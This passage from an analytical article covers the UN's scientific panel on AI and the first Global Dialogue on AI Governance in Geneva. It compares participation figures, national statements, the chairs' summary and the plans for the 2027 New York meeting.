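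The critics wanted the panel to publish its methods, its members' interests and the terms of its funding. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has also given money to Tech Policy Press. Members have to disclose their interests, according to the United Nations page, but the critics wanted those disclosures made public.

#### Science and politics

In an article written three weeks before the report came out, Oweke argues that governments ignore scientists who seem remote from their concerns, but can also damage scientists' credibility by interfering. The UN's climate panel deals with both problems by letting governments help set the questions and approve the summaries, while experts keep control of the evidence. That process takes six or seven years, which would be too slow for AI. The AI panel works much faster, with less time for review and fewer formal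 links to governments.

Tucker and colleagues were unsure whether governments could filter the AI panel's reports. It is fairly clear that they can't, since the UN's page describes the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval". At the launch, a journalist asked Bengio whether a panel that makes no recommendations would be as ineffective as early climate reports. He defended leaving them out, replying that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He said recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized", and that governments had the Global Dialogue for that.

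His answer is reasonable if governments do their part at the Dialogue. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres told them "do not wait" at the launch. They met five days later.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports the same number of participants but from more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers. By any of these counts, far more governments took part than at Bletchley Park.

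The chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, organised the programme around four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. According to the United Nations page on the Dialogue, they drew these from subjects in the resolution. Each theme had its own plenary session, so both agendas had an obvious place on the programme.

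During six months of consultations before the Dialogue, governments and others sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. But people at the Dialogue often used "safety" for present harms, and Guterres stressed the safety of children, so the groups that put safety first may not have been worried mostly about catastrophe.

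Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He proposed a pledge on child safety and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, talked about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. eTrade for all reported that panellists in the sessions on rights discussed privacy, discrimination and fair legal process, and asked for concrete obligations and "red lines". The Geneva meeting therefore addressed discrimination more clearly than the declarations from Paris or New Delhi did.

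#### What the national statements had in common

The EJIL: Talk! post compares the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centred AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for the developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building.

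The division is not simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan is rich and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. Leaving a phrase out is also weaker than opposing it, particularly for a large bloc that has to negotiate every line, but the omission does show the bloc's priorities. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, likewise called for financing and measurable progress on capacity.

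The legal scholars' comparison found that access to AI, together with the ability to govern its use, was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments. The scholars thought the statements contained very little about where governments could work to prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. Many delegations wanted coordination, but they had no shared plan for frontier AI.

Access also matters to the other two agendas. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that few governments have the staff to assess the most capable systems. A country with its own testers could check a frontier model for dangerous abilities and a welfare system for bias. The money could pay for testers, or only for computers and subscriptions, depending on what governments agree.

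#### The United States

The United States took part at the working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. By contrast, the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

At a US-led meeting on technology supply chains in late June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, an initiative led by China. The two countries with the most frontier companies were both putting effort into alternative groups they could lead, which makes it less likely that either would accept limits from the UN.

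#### The chairs' summary

The chairs published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the four points on which they saw governments and others beginning to agree:

- AI could do much for development, if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions need sustained investment.
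- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The third point explicitly includes present harms, even though the Group of 77 did not mention human rights. Catastrophic risks do not appear in this short version or among the recurring themes that CADE picks out. The full summary may still include them, but their absence here suggests that they were not among the main points of agreement. The Center on International Cooperation quotes the chairs as writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

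The four points contain no commitments, and the resolution did not require more. The most practical step on present harms that week came from a separate meeting on 8 July, where 180 people discussed what should follow the Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that they launched a project to build human rights checks into the design of AI products, with the UN human rights office as one of the partners.

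### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder than the one in Geneva, where the chairs could simply record that views differed. The General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its chairs on 16 October. Besides running the meeting, they have to hold talks in which governments agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Governments will use the result when they review the Global Digital Compact in September.

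The panel's next annual report is due in time for the meeting. The panel also planned shorter briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. It had begun publishing briefs by November. Those three subjects mostly concern present harms, so briefs on them could answer some of the early criticism. None is about discrimination or work, although the panel mentioned possible briefs on legal systems and financial markets, where biased decisions can do a lot of damage.

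Access is the easiest topic for a common understanding, and child safety is probably next, since Guterres and the first chairs supported it. September's call for mandatory testing will make frontier AI harder to leave out than it was in Geneva, although neither the United States nor China signed the call. The panel has three years, but governments have not yet agreed to hold a third Dialogue.
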